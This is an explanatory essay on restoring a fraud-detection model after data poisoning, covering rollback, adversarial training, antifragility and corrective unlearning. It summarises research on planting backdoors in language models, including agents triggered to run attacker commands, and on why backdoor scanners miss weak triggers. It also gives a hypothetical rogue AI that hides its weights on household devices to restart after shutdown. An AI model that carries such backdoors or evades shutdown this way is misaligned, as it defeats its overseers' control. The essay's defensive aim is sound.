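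The limits may also conflict. The company might want a filter that catches 90% of fraud, blocks at most 1.5% of honest payments in each group and sends no more than 200 payments a day to the reviewers. If its engineers can't build one, somebody has to decide which limit to relax. Sending more payments to the reviewers would cost the company more in wages, while blocking more honest payments would harm customers, probably those with short card histories.

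## The case for bringing back a changed system

If the payments company restores the day-40 filter, or rebuilds a clean one by replay, and changes nothing else, the same poisoned examples would probably work again. The attack could succeed a month later even if the repaired filter meets every limit the company sets.

The fraudsters are also better prepared than they were the first time. They know that 100 examples a day are enough, that nobody noticed for twenty days, and perhaps what gave them away. The main argument for the changed-state target is that a rollback returns the filter to its day 40 state, while the fraudsters keep what they had learned by day 60.

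This argument is weaker when nobody is exploiting the vulnerability. For example, if a power cut corrupts the weights, the next power cut is no more likely to corrupt them than the first was.

### Recovery after a loss of control

Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, applies this reasoning on the largest scale. He plans for incidents in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly. Stopping them could mean shutting down data centres, networks or even power plants. His account of recovery therefore covers both the AI systems and society, including supply chains, financial institutions and government.

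The paper separates containment, which stops the incident, from threat neutralisation, which removes its source. Operators who lift containment before removing the source face the same threat again. In the paper's hypothetical example, a rogue AI has hidden pieces of its weights on many household devices, along with a program that monitors the news for signs that the shutdown is ending. The program then restarts the AI, which now has knowledge from its failed attempt. The paper is a planning framework and includes no experiments.

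Gruetzemacher writes that recovery is "not just about restoring systems to their pre-incident state". He thinks operators should also use what they learned to strengthen their defences, and should keep the ability to change course later. He would consider a recovery inadequate if it restored the infrastructure but concentrated power.

He recommends fewer changes after accidents. When many AI systems react to one another too quickly for people to intervene, automatic circuit breakers can separate them, much as a stock exchange halts trading in a crash. The breakers are designed for a quick reset, and operators may only need to disable whatever let the systems coordinate. He still recommends restarting the systems in a "safe mode" and keeping them there until operators have confirmed that the threat is gone.

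### Adjusting how a system adapts

Woods's case for change also applies when there is no attacker. A system can lose its graceful extensibility, the ability to stretch to handle a surprise, by what Woods calls getting stuck in outdated approaches. People under pressure to keep production going explain away growing evidence that their usual methods no longer work. A company could get stuck this way if it restores the old filter after every attack because that worked last time.

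In his 2018 theory of graceful extensibility, Woods argues that a system can keep adapting over the long term only if its parts can "adjust how" they adapt. *Plus c'est la même chose, plus ça change* (2021), a blog post on the theory, compares this to double-loop learning, the management theorist Chris Argyris's term for revising both decisions and the rules behind them. The fraud filter adapts when it trains on tonight's batch, and the company adjusts how it adapts by changing which examples a batch may contain or how far one night's training may move the weights. Rolling back the weights does not change those rules.

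Woods (2018) adds that the ability to change a plan has to exist before anyone needs it. For example, the payments company can limit the examples it accepts from each merchant only if it already records which merchant each example came from.

### Three places to make a change

Another post on the same blog, *dealing with new kinds of trouble* (2021), points out that software engineers usually think of a system as hardware and software. When operators rescue it from an unfamiliar failure, the engineers conclude that the system couldn't cope. But if the operators count as part of the system, it did cope, because they changed its settings or how they worked.

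So the company can make changes in the model, in the safeguards around it, or in the organisation that runs it:

| Where | Possible change | Can the day-40 weights stay exactly as they were? |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Train the filter on deliberately disguised fraud | No |
| Safeguards | Accept at most five examples a day from any merchant, and raise an alarm when approvals for one merchant code jump | Yes |
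| Organisation | Let night staff stop the training job without asking a manager | Yes |

The company can therefore restore the weights to their earlier state and bring everything else back in a changed state. In one such example from Gruetzemacher, an AI agent spreads malware from a data centre. The developers shut it down and run any further evaluations of the same model in a more secure environment.

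Changes outside the model are often quicker to make and easier to undo. With the five-example limit, fraudsters would need accounts at twenty merchants to submit 100 examples a day. But if they get those accounts, they can poison the filter as easily as before.

### Adversarial training

The main way to make a model itself harder to fool is adversarial training, in which developers train it on examples that an attacker, usually a simulated one, has altered to cause mistakes. The usual formula is

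min_θ E_(x,y) [ max_(δ∈S) L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is a payment, y is its correct label, δ is an alteration to the payment, S is the set of alterations the attacker may make, and L is the filter's error. The aim is to find the weights θ that give the smallest average error when the attacker makes the alteration in S that causes the largest error on each payment.

Training alternates between the two parts. With the weights fixed, a program searches for the most damaging alteration of each payment. The training algorithm then adjusts the weights to reduce the error on those altered payments, and the search starts again. In this invented example, the table gives the error on one fraudulent payment for two possible sets of weights:

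| | Unaltered | Smaller amount | Different hour | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights A | 5 | 40 | 10 | 40 |
| Weights B | 8 | 12 | 9 | 12 |

Ordinary training on this payment would favour A, which has the smaller error on the unaltered version. Adversarial training would favour B, because an attacker can push its error no higher than 12. In exchange, the company accepts a slightly larger error on unaltered payments.

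This training would not have stopped the attack on the payments company. The formula covers payments that an attacker alters before the filter classifies them, and it treats the label y as correct, but these fraudsters put false labels into the training data. The limit on examples from each merchant addresses their method more directly.

The protection also covers only alterations in S, which the engineers have to specify. *Adversarial Resilience Learning* (Fischer, Memmen and colleagues, 2018) proposes training an attacker as well as a defender, so that the attacker might find methods nobody listed. In its design for a simulated power grid, the attacker earns rewards for making the grid perform worse and the defender for keeping it near normal. Each has its own measurements and controls, and neither is told about the other. The implementation was only preliminary, and the paper's graph of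 a system that fails under one shock and then withstands the next is hypothetical.

### Antifragility as a convex response

The essayist and former trader Nassim Nicholas Taleb coined the word "antifragile" for things that benefit from shocks. Taleb and Douady (2012), in *Mathematical Definition, Mapping, and Detection of (Anti)Fragility*, define it mathematically as a positive sensitivity to volatility. Taleb and West (2022), in *Working With Convex Responses*, give a simple calculation that compares uneven stress with steady stress:

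F = [f(x + λ) + f(x − λ)] / 2 − f(x)

Here x is the usual amount of stress, λ is how far it swings up and down, and f(x) is the system's response. If f measures something good, a positive F means the system does better when the stress varies. The response is then convex over that range, meaning the graph of f curves upwards.

Suppose the company runs a test attack of strength x each month, and f(x) is the percentage of fraud the filter catches a month later. With x = 2 and λ = 1, two invented filters give:

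Filter A, f(x) = 90 − x²: F = (89 + 81)/2 − 86 = −1

Filter B, f(x) = 80 + x²: F = (81 + 89)/2 − 84 = +1

Filter A is fragile because it does worse when attacks alternate between weak and strong than when they are all of medium strength. Filter B does better when attacks alternate, because it gains more from the strong attack than it misses from the weak one. Taleb and West mention a medical example of the same pattern. Constant high pressure from a ventilator harms patients, but occasional spikes can help reopen collapsed air sacs in the lungs.

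Filter B can't keep improving like this, because at x = 5 the formula would give a catch rate of 105% of fraud. The curve has to flatten or turn down before then. Taleb and West treat antifragility as limited to a range of stress and to a single variable. A filter that benefits from attacks with disguised payments may still be fragile to false labels.

A positive F alone also doesn't make a system antifragile. A filter that caught 80%, 75% and 74% of fraud after attacks of strength 1, 2 and 3 would have an F of +2, even though it caught less after each stronger attack. Taleb and West call a convex response antifragile only if it is beneficial, and they also require a limit on the worst losses, because a system has to survive a shock to gain from it.

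Antifragility therefore differs from graceful extensibility, although a reader commenting under *dealing with new kinds of trouble* equates them. A hospital that copes with a disaster by calling in extra staff shows graceful extensibility, because it has stretched its limits. It is antifragile only if the stress leaves it better prepared for the next disaster.

### The argument for antifragile AI

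Jin and Lee (2025) argue in *Position* that AI developers should aim for systems whose safety improves with exposure to new stresses. They object to testing a model once against a fixed list of threats, because the threats change. They note that prompts for getting around a language model's safety rules often appear within days of the rules being updated.

They also argue that an operator can keep making the same bad choice after any amount of training on familiar data. Suppose the company thinks that learning from unchecked labels saves $110,000 a month and that checking the labels first would save $100,000, because the checks delay learning. The estimate for checking is right, but the company has treated poisoning as impossible, when it costs $40,000 a month on average. Unchecked learning actually saves $70,000, so the company has chosen the option that is $30,000 a month worse. Rolling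 the filter back or replaying its training would not correct the company's estimate for unchecked learning.

The theorem Jin and Lee rely on shows that, in any environment with at least three states and two steps, some mistaken beliefs would lead to a disastrous choice. It doesn't show that a particular operator holds those beliefs, so it supports a weaker claim than their conclusion that catastrophic failures of this kind are inevitable in complex systems.

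The theory also does not show that a given AI system improves under stress. In *Antifragility = Elasticity + Resilience + Machine Learning*, De Florio (2014) proposes a system that ranks its past responses to threats and uses the ranking to choose later ones. He conjectures that more threats would give the system more insight, but leaves simulations for future work. *When Stress Becomes Signal* (2026) tests whether the response of groups of language-model agents to stress is compatible with later antifragile adaptation, but does not claim that the groups immediately improve.

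Experience can also make a system worse, as happened with the coding agent that stored strategies in memory. A company that calls its filter antifragile should be able to show f(x) measured at several attack strengths, and whether the filter got worse at anything else. We can learn whether changed systems have fewer incidents in practice only from their later records.

### Objections to changing the system

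An attacker can steer a system that adapts to attacks. Suppose fraudsters make 500 clumsy purchases with stolen cards at one chain of bakeries. The card company's fraud filter catches them all, the company trains it harder on these cases, and it begins to block the bakeries' honest customers. When these customers complain, the company loosens the filter, which may be what the fraudsters wanted.

The company can reduce this risk by making some changes where the fraudsters' data have no direct effect. For example, a merchant limit written by an engineer doesn't change when someone sends more payments. The company can also test each new version of the model against its limits for every group of customers, which would reveal the blocked bakery customers if the company counts them separately. Jin and Lee recommend running stress tests in simulation or on a small scale, where a failure is recoverable.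 This protects customers from the experiment, but an attacker can still influence what the company chooses to simulate.

Another objection is that operators may focus on the last attack and neglect everything else. A filter that blocks every payment with the unusual merchant code will stop the old fraud, but it will also block honest payments with that code, and the fraudsters can switch to a different one. Retraining can also weaken abilities nobody was watching, as it did when it lowered the Llama model's reading score.

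Woods's reply draws on the practice of organisations that run large digital services. After a failure, they hold reviews without assigning blame and try to build general skills, such as spotting anomalies and stopping failures from spreading, because they expect the next failure to be different. Practice in tracing a bad batch to its source would help the payments company against more attacks than a ban on one merchant code, which is useful against only one. General skills are harder to test, though, and the company still has to close the gap the fraudsters used.

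A much-changed system also loses its test record. The day-40 filter closely resembled earlier versions, so their results were some evidence of how it would behave. A new kind of model lacks that evidence. Jin and Lee acknowledge that some people accept a fixed level of risk in return for simpler certification, but reply that this ignores rare catastrophes, which become almost certain over a long enough period. That is a reason to change something, but it doesn't replace the missing test results. They also concede that traditional robustness may be enough in stable, predictable settings. Where it isn't, the company can change the safeguards and the organisation first, keep the tested weights in service, and run a changed model beside them until it has its own test record.

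### How far a system can change

At some point a changed system becomes a new system rather than a recovered version of the old one, and it should then go through the approval a new system would need. De Florio offers a way to draw that line by defining resilience as "robust system identity persistence", meaning that a system stays what it is while it and its surroundings change.

De Florio's main examples are computers that have to keep up with events in real time. A hard real-time system keeps its delays below a small fixed limit, a soft one keeps them small on average, and a best-effort system, such as an internet video call, guarantees neither. He treats each class as a contract, and a system's identity is the class it belongs to. If heavier traffic makes a hard real-time system miss its limit, that is an identity failure even though nobody altered its program.

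The payments company could write such a contract for its filter. For example, it could require the filter to block no more than 1.5% of honest payments in any customer group, and allow it only to approve a payment, block it or refer it to staff.

| After recovery | Same identity under this contract? |
|---|---|
| Retrained weights that meet the limit | Yes |
| A different kind of model that meets the limit | Yes |
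| Day-40 weights that now block 3% of honest payments in one group because habits have changed | No |
| Day-40 weights with a new power to freeze accounts | No |

On this account, the number of altered weights doesn't matter, and a system can lose its identity even if no weights change. Whether it keeps its identity depends on what the company puts in the contract, so a vague contract would let almost any replacement count as the same system.

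A fixed contract also guards against slow drift. Suppose the company instead accepts any version whose rate of blocked honest payments is at most 0.1 percentage points above the previous night's. The rate could rise from 1% to 7% in sixty nights without the filter failing the check. Under the contract, the filter would fail on the sixth night, at 1.6%. De Florio warns that such drift can go unnoticed, and cites a remark that engineers design an aircraft to the right specifications but nobody goes back to see whether it is still robust.

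The contract doesn't determine how much testing a changed system needs. A different kind of model can have the same identity as the old filter but no record of its own, so the company should repeat all the old tests on it. If the company restores the day-40 weights and gives the filter the power to freeze accounts, it can reuse the results on how well the filter recognises fraud, but it has no results on what happens to customers whose accounts the filter freezes by mistake.

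## Whether the earlier state was sound and still fits

The payments company loads its day-40 snapshot whether it does a plain rollback or aims for the clean-history target, which also requires replaying the later nights. Both plans fail if the snapshot already contains poison. A plain rollback can also fail because customers and fraudsters no longer behave as they did on day 40.

### If the attack began on day 31

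The company dated the attack to day 41 because false labels on payments with the unusual merchant code became common in its data that day. Suppose the fraudsters had started ten days earlier with a trial of 30 examples a day, too few for anyone to notice, and raised the number to 100 on day 41.

| | Attack began on day 41 | Attack began on day 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned examples the day-40 filter has learned from | 0 | 300 |
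| Last clean snapshot | Day 40 | Day 30 |
| Legitimate examples lost by returning to it | 198,000 | 297,700 |

In the second case, the day-40 filter may already have the backdoor. Replaying the next twenty nights on clean data would not reliably remove it. The 300 early examples also remain in the data store, because the company quarantined only days 41 to 60.

Late detection makes this mistake more likely. The attack must have started between the last check that would have revealed it and the day somebody noticed it. If the company had tested the filter with many kinds of disguised fraud on day 38, it would have only a few days to search. If it had watched only overall accuracy, it would have to search back to when the fraudsters could first submit examples.

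Now that the company knows the merchant code, it can load old snapshots and see which ones approve fraudulent payments that carry it. If the backdoor never weakened, the company can search sixty snapshots in about six tests by halving the period with each test. But this finds the first snapshot that approves these payments, which may be several nights later than the first poisoned example. To find that example, the company has to search the data store for "genuine" labels that banks later contradicted. Neither search will find a second trigger that nobody suspects.

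If doubt remains, the company can go back further than the evidence requires. In the earlier cost example, the backdoor cost $1,000 a day and the day-40 filter caught 92 of 100 other frauds, worth $100 each. If the day-30 filter catches 90, using it instead costs $200 a day. Going back to day 30 is then cheaper if the chance that the day-40 snapshot has a working backdoor is more than 20%.

### How many poisoned examples are enough

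By day 40 the filter has seen 400,000 examples, so 300 poisoned ones are less than 0.1% of the total. Researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities ran the largest experiment on whether so few can matter, and its results suggest that the percentage is the wrong measure.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 language models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Larger models trained on proportionally more text, and for the two smallest sizes they also tried half and double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the text and trained every combination three times. Each poisoned document contained a trigger followed by gibberish.

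A successful attack would make the model write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. The researchers measured this by the rise in perplexity, which is higher for less predictable text. A rise of more than 50 meant the text was visibly damaged. The rise exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 documents, but the attack failed with 100.

| Model | Share of training text in 250 poisoned documents | Did the backdoor work? |
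|---|---|---|
| 600 million parameters | 0.0035% | Yes |
| 13 billion parameters | 0.00016% | Yes |

The larger model saw more than twenty times as much clean text, but this did not protect it.

Another of their experiments is closer to the filter's nightly updates. They fine-tuned an existing 8-billion-parameter Llama model to refuse harmful requests, but included some poisoned examples that taught it to comply when a trigger appeared. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made very little difference to the attack. Clarke and colleagues also found that more clean data did not dilute the poison.

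The figure of 250 documents is much less general than the finding about percentages. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and Matsuoka points out that the result doesn't show 250 documents could teach a frontier model to steal data. Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether these backdoors would survive the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant.

A follow-up, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), addressed both questions. The researchers trained models to act as command-line agents. They poisoned 0.1% of the original training text to plant a backdoor meant to make an agent run an attacker's command, and kept all later training clean. Each agent had 32 attempts at every test prompt. With a trigger that can occur naturally in users' requests, the smallest model ran the command at least once on 13.1% of prompts, the middle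 one on 51.9%, and the largest, which had 4 billion parameters, on 92.7%.

With a rare string as the trigger, the largest model's figure was 10.5%. In a single training run with 2,500 poisoned documents, ten times as many as were enough to produce gibberish, it was 1.4%. So the number of poisoned documents an attacker needs depends heavily on the behaviour and the trigger. Researchers haven't settled when that number matters and when the percentage of poisoned training data does, and *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) cites recent work whose formulas include the percentage.

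Getting even a small number of documents into the training data can take many attempts. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) estimates that a comment planted on a web page has a 0.13% chance of ending up in a training set. An attacker would therefore need to post on about 190,000 pages to place 250 documents, a task described in the paper as feasible with automated commenting. It is much easier for the fraudsters, because their payments go straight into the nightly batch.

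None of these experiments used a fraud filter, so the company can't use them to determine whether 300 examples were enough. But they show that a tiny poisoned share isn't sufficient reason to call the day-40 snapshot clean. Ordinary tests wouldn't settle whether it is clean either, since Hu and colleagues' largest poisoned models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks and the clean one averaged 58.3%.

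### Scanning a snapshot for backdoors

A company that doesn't know the trigger could try scanning the model for signs of a backdoor. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) presents a scanner for language models, and *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), by Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, describes it in detail.

The scanner relies on the fact that backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that planted the backdoor. When given only the formatting markers that normally surround a chat message, such a model often prints fragments of those examples, sometimes including the trigger. The scanner collects this text, picks out suspicious phrases and tries each one in a prompt. A real trigger draws the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and makes its output far more predictable. Part of the trigger often produces these effects, so the scanner doesn't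 need the exact phrase.

Matsuoka reports that the scanner found 36 of 41 poisoned models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. This is a good result, but 13 clean models is a small sample. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have about a 5% chance of clearing all 13.

Microsoft acknowledges that the scanner needs access to the model's weights, works best when the trigger always produces the same response, and may miss other kinds of backdoor. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) shows how it might miss one. The test model had a backdoor that responded to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 texts sampled from the model related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it. The paper tested the memorisation idea, not the complete scanner, but a scanner that starts from such samples would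 have had very little evidence of the backdoor to use.

Weak backdoors, whose triggers work less reliably, can also escape detection. TrojAI, a research programme of the US intelligence community, tested many detectors on models that its own testers had poisoned. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes four detectors that perfectly separated poisoned from clean language models when every trigger worked more than 95% of the time. On 12 models with less reliable triggers, their results varied widely, and the worst were little better than guessing. But in another test, on models that answer questions about a text, most detectors did almost as well on weak backdoors as on strong ones.

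This is a problem for a company trying to date an attack, because the snapshots it most needs to judge come from the first few nights, when the filter had learned from the fewest poisoned examples and any backdoor was probably weakest. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* likewise found that detectors' success depends heavily on how intensely the model trained on the poisoned data.

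Reese and colleagues found that detectors can mistake learned shortcuts, such as an image model's association of cows with grassy backgrounds, for planted triggers. Harmless differences in training can also cause false alarms. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), a detector flagged two of six clean models, both trained with a quarter of the usual learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights). Correcting for the overall size of the weight changes removed both false alarms, and the detector still caught every poisoned model in that test.

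Unlike someone inspecting a downloaded model, the payments company can compare its model with its own older snapshots. This is an advantage because Reese and colleagues report that weight-based methods work best on small models with reference copies available.

How much a clean scan should reassure the company depends mainly on how many backdoors the scanner misses. Suppose the company puts the chance that the day-40 snapshot has a working backdoor at 30%, and that two invented scanners for fraud filters each flag 5% of clean snapshots:

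| Share of backdoors the scanner finds | Chance of a backdoor after a clean scan | Chance of a backdoor after an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 88% | 5% | 88% |
| 30% | 24% | 72% |

If the better scanner finds nothing, the chance that the day-40 snapshot is compromised falls well below 20%, the point at which returning to day 30 becomes cheaper, so the company can use the day-40 snapshot. It should still go back to day 30 after a clean result from the weaker scanner.

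### A robot that learned in the dark

Even a clean snapshot may no longer suit the system's surroundings. *Modeling Resilience of Collaborative AI Systems* (Rimawi, Liotta and colleagues, 2024) studies a robot arm that learns from a person to sort red, green and blue objects into three boxes. For each object, a camera records the colours and the robot estimates how likely each box is to be the right one. If the highest probability is at least 0.4, the robot sorts the object itself. Otherwise a person sorts it, and the robot learns by watching.

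The main measure is the autonomous classification ratio, the share of the last five objects that the robot sorted without help. During a steady period of 34 objects, the ratio never fell below 0.40, and the researchers took this as the lowest acceptable level. When they then switched off the light above the conveyor belt, the colours looked different to the camera and the ratio dropped to zero. With the person's help, the robot learned to sort in the dark, and the ratio recovered.

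The researchers then switched the light back on, restoring the original conditions. The robot's performance fell a second time anyway, and it recovered only after learning from the person again.

Over the 82 objects counted for the dark period, the ratio was below the acceptable level 23 times and above it 59 times. The person sorted 44 of the 82, or 54%. The standard for recovery was rather low, since a robot that sorted two objects in five could pass. The ratio also measures only who sorted an object, not whether it went into the right box, so a confident robot whose mistakes nobody corrected would score well. These results come from a single run with one robot.

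Still, the experiment shows why a snapshot's age is a poor guide to whether it fits. A copy saved just before the light went off would have been of little use in the dark. Once the light was back on, the same copy would probably have been better than the robot's current state, although the researchers didn't try restoring one. Similarly, the day-40 fraud filter may do badly during the holiday season that began on day 45, then do better than the day-60 filter once the season ends.

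Rimawi (2025), in *Green Resilience of Cyber-Physical Systems*, a doctoral dissertation, compared the robot's own rule with three programs that helped decide whether the robot or the person should sort each object:

| What guided the decision | Recovered in the dark? | Recovered after the light returned? |
|---|---|---|
| The robot's own rule | Yes | Yes |
| A weighted score of speed and environmental cost | No | No |
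| A calculation from game theory | Yes | Yes |
| A reinforcement learning agent, which learned from rewards | Yes | No |

With the weighted score, the robot never returned to an acceptable level, even in the light it had first learned in. Rimawi attributes this to long training on dark images. Restoring a snapshot from before the disturbance could be the quickest way for such a robot to recover.

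Each row records one run, so the table can't show which program is best. Rimawi also ran each method 100 times in simulation. With darkened images, the disrupted period lasted 138 objects on average under the robot's own rule and between 115 and 122 with help. With another distortion, meant to imitate an attack, all four averages were between 62 and 65, so the help made little difference.

### Catastrophic forgetting

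The second drop is catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses an earlier ability by learning something new. If none of the current training examples come from the old conditions, nothing in training prevents weight changes that increase the error under those conditions.

A model can forget even when it has room for both abilities. Suppose it has two weights, w and b, and its output is w in the light and w + b in the dark. The right output is 1 in the light and 3 in the dark, so the squared errors are (w − 1)² and (w + b − 3)². The model has first learned in the light, with b starting at zero:

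| Training | w | b | Error in the light | Error in the dark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light only, at the start | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Then dark only | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Then dark and light mixed, instead | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

In the second row, training raises both weights equally because both affect the output in the dark. This solves the new problem but makes the old answer wrong. The values in the third row solve both problems, but the model reaches them only if training still includes old examples. For the fraud filter, this means including some ordinary payments from earlier months in each nightly batch. Without b, the model could not tell light from dark, and mixed training would compromise at w = 2, with an error of 1 in both conditions.

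Rimawi tried to limit the harm without using old examples. When the robot went through several disturbances and repairs in a row under its own rule, its performance became less steady. Its "fluctuation ratio", which measures swings between acceptable and unacceptable performance, was 0.35 and 0.36 in the first two phases and 1.6 and 1.4 in the last two. With the reinforcement learning agent helping throughout, the four ratios were 0.04, 0.05, 0.17 and 0.03.

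That is a large improvement, but it doesn't show that the robot remembered more. The agent decides who sorts each object and does nothing to preserve the old weights, so it may have made relearning quicker instead. In the single real run with this agent, its help ended before the light came back on. The robot then forgot what it had learned and did not return to a steady state. This result supports continuing the help after a disturbance ends, because the robot also has to learn the change back to normal.

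Forgetting can help by wearing away a backdoor. When Souly and colleagues continued training a poisoned model on clean text, a backdoor that made it switch from English to German slowly became less reliable. The rate of decline depended on how they had mixed in the poison, but they had too few cases to explain the pattern. So the company can't assume that ten clean nights would have removed a backdoor, or that the older learning survived ten poisoned ones.

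### When an earlier state is a good target

An earlier state is worth restoring if the company has a complete snapshot from before the first bad example and that snapshot still performs well enough under present conditions. The best case is an attack that the company notices quickly and can trace to one source, while customers' habits have barely changed. An older snapshot can also work well for a seasonal system if the old conditions have returned.

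In doubtful cases, the company can learn a lot from experiments on copies, provided it has kept the right records:

| What is in doubt | Records needed | Experiment |
|---|---|---|
| When the poisoning began | Source, arrival date and original label of each example | Test old snapshots with the suspected trigger and search the data for false labels |
| Whether 300 examples were enough | The day-30 snapshot and the batches from days 31 to 40 | Repeat those ten nights with and without the suspect examples, then compare the filters |
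| Whether a scanner would notice a weak backdoor | Several snapshots known to be clean | Plant backdoors of different strengths in isolated copies and scan them alongside the clean ones |
| Whether the snapshot still fits | Recent payments with confirmed outcomes | Run the candidate snapshots side by side on those payments |

In the second experiment, the company should repeat both versions several times, because a single pair of filters could differ by chance. The last experiment involves a delay because banks may confirm a fraud only weeks after the payment. If a holiday season has just begun, the newest confirmed payments may come from before it, so the company will have to watch the restored filter closely for a while.

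The two requirements can also conflict. The day-30 snapshot may be clean but out of date, while the day-40 one fits better but may contain a backdoor. The company could then start from day 30 and replay the legitimate examples from days 31 to 60. Because old snapshots can serve as starting points, it should keep some that are too old to put back into service.

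## Whether the damage is removed or only hidden

After a repair, the fraud filter may block every test payment that carries the fraudsters' merchant code and still contain a weakened backdoor. The test may not detect it, but a few more nights of training could bring it back. Residue is the influence of an incident that remains after recovery but doesn't show up in ordinary tests.

The clean-history target allows no residue, while the functional target allows residue that does no harm. But the company can't guarantee that a weakness it hasn't found is harmless. Both targets therefore depend on how thoroughly a repair removes the damage, and experiments on this seem to contradict each other. Every repair fails on poisoned models in some experiments, while a few hundred harmless examples appear to fix them in others.

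### When the company finds only part of the poison

Suppose the engineers find 1,600 of the 2,000 poisoned examples. They return to the day-40 snapshot and replay the twenty nights without those 1,600, but the replay still trains the filter on the 400 they missed, about twenty a night. This retraining would be ideal if the aim were privacy, because a person who asks for deletion specifies exactly what to delete.

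Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, named this problem. Corrective unlearning means removing the influence of bad data from a trained model when its developers have identified only some of that data. The share they have identified is

α = (bad examples found) / (all bad examples) = 1,600 / 2,000 = 0.8

Goel and colleagues score a repair on two measures. Corrected accuracy is how often the model is right about the affected inputs, which for the filter are payments with the fraudsters' merchant code. Retain accuracy is how often it is right about all other inputs. They compare both with the results of retraining without any of the bad data, and a good method comes close to those results even when α is small.

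In their main test, they put a small white patch on 500 of the 50,000 photos in CIFAR-10, a standard collection with ten categories, and gave all 500 the same label. They then gave each repair method between 10% and 100% of the poisoned photos. Retraining without the identified photos brought no improvement when less than 80% of the poisoned photos were identified, and even 80% was not enough to remove the backdoor. At 80%, 100 poisoned photos remained among 49,600, or 0.2%, which is the same share as the filter's 400 missed examples among 198,400.

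Clarke and colleagues found that clean examples of the same task can strengthen a backdoor in a photo classifier. A fraud filter may behave differently, but the company shouldn't expect 198,000 legitimate payments to cancel the effect of the other 400.

The results were different for errors without a trigger. When Goel and colleagues swapped the labels of half the cats and half the dogs, retraining helped steadily more as they identified more of the errors. If the fraudsters had only wanted to make the filter worse at judging one kind of payment, retraining after finding 80% of their examples might have repaired much of the damage.

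### Shrinking the weights behind a backdoor

One method, Selective Synaptic Dampening (SSD), removed the backdoor when Goel and colleagues had identified only a tenth of the poisoned photos. It involves no retraining, so the model can't learn from the missed poison again. For each weight, SSD estimates F, its importance to the identified poison, and A, its average importance to all the training data. If F is more than c times A, then

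new weight = old weight × min(λ × A / F, 1)

The operator chooses c, which determines how many weights shrink, and λ, which determines how far. In this invented example, c is 10 and λ is 1:

| Weight | F | A | F / A | Effect of SSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serves mainly the backdoor | 40 | 2 | 20 | Shrinks to 5% of its value |
| Serves ordinary payments too | 6 | 3 | 2 | Stays the same |
| Useful, but A is estimated as 0.1 instead of 2 | 3 | 0.1 | 30 | Shrinks to 3% by mistake |

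The missed poison is part of the training data, so it counts towards A, but its share is too small to change the average much.

SSD depends on the damage being concentrated in a few weights. Goel and colleagues found some weights with a ratio of about 800 in the model with the patch backdoor. In the model that confused cats and dogs, no ratio reached 200, and SSD did not help. SSD also reduced retain accuracy in the backdoor test, by 8.94 points on CIFAR-10 and 3.25 on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with a hundred categories.

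Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup (2024), in *Potion*, blame much of this loss on mistakes like the one in the third row. They changed the importance estimate to produce fewer extreme values and automated the choice of how strongly to shrink the weights. The operator can't measure the effect on undiscovered poison, so the automated search uses the identified poison as a stand-in and goes slightly further than that poison alone would require.

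They tested photo collections with 0.2%, 1% or 2% of the training data poisoned, and with anything from a single poisoned photo to all of them identified. A photo with the trigger counts as "healed" if the model recognises what it really shows. The averages were:

| Method | Triggered photos healed | Loss of ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining without the identified poison | 40.68% | Not given |
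| SSD | 83.41% | 5.68 points |
| Potion | 93.72% | 1.41 points |

So a method that edits weights can do better than retraining if much of the poison is still in the data. However, Potion can fail badly when more of the data is poisoned. *Subtract the Corruption* (2025) compared it with a method that estimates the change the poison made to the weights and subtracts it. With 2% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, Potion kept ordinary accuracy at 95.3% and cut the backdoor's success rate from 100% to 2.3%. With 10% poisoned, accuracy fell to 18.2%, not far above the 10% expected from guessing. With 20% poisoned, accuracy was 12.3%, and the backdoor still worked 83.3% of the time. Potion did much better on CIFAR-100, where accuracy never fell below 73%.

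The subtraction method kept the backdoor's success rate at or below 2.3% in all six of these tests. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 ranged from 77.7% to 90.8%, compared with almost 96% for an ideal reference model. The fraudsters poisoned 1% of each batch, which is within the range where Potion worked well, but the company would still need to test Potion on a fraud filter.

Newatia, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) report in *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* that a more recent method, RELOAD, achieves corrective unlearning when only 10% of the corrupted data have been identified. RELOAD starts from the gradient for all the training data, saved when training ended, and subtracts the gradient for the data the operator wants to keep. The difference shows how the unwanted data influence the weights. RELOAD takes one step against that influence, resets the weights most closely tied to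 it, and then trains the model on the remaining data.

That last step is a reason for caution, because the remaining data would include the unidentified 90% of the corruption. Further training on contaminated data did little against the patch backdoor in Goel and colleagues' tests. The payments company should check that RELOAD works on backdoors, not only on general label errors, before relying on it.

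The filter has an advantage over a photo classifier because it uses only two labels. In a test on medical scans labelled as containing tumour tissue or not, Goel and colleagues found that a method called SCRUB worked well even when little of the poison had been identified. SCRUB pushes the model away from its answers on the bad examples. With ten categories, this could lead the model to another wrong answer, but with two, the only other answer is the right one. Pushing the filter away from "genuine" on the poisoned payments would therefore push it towards "fraudulent".

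### Tracing the poison from one bad decision

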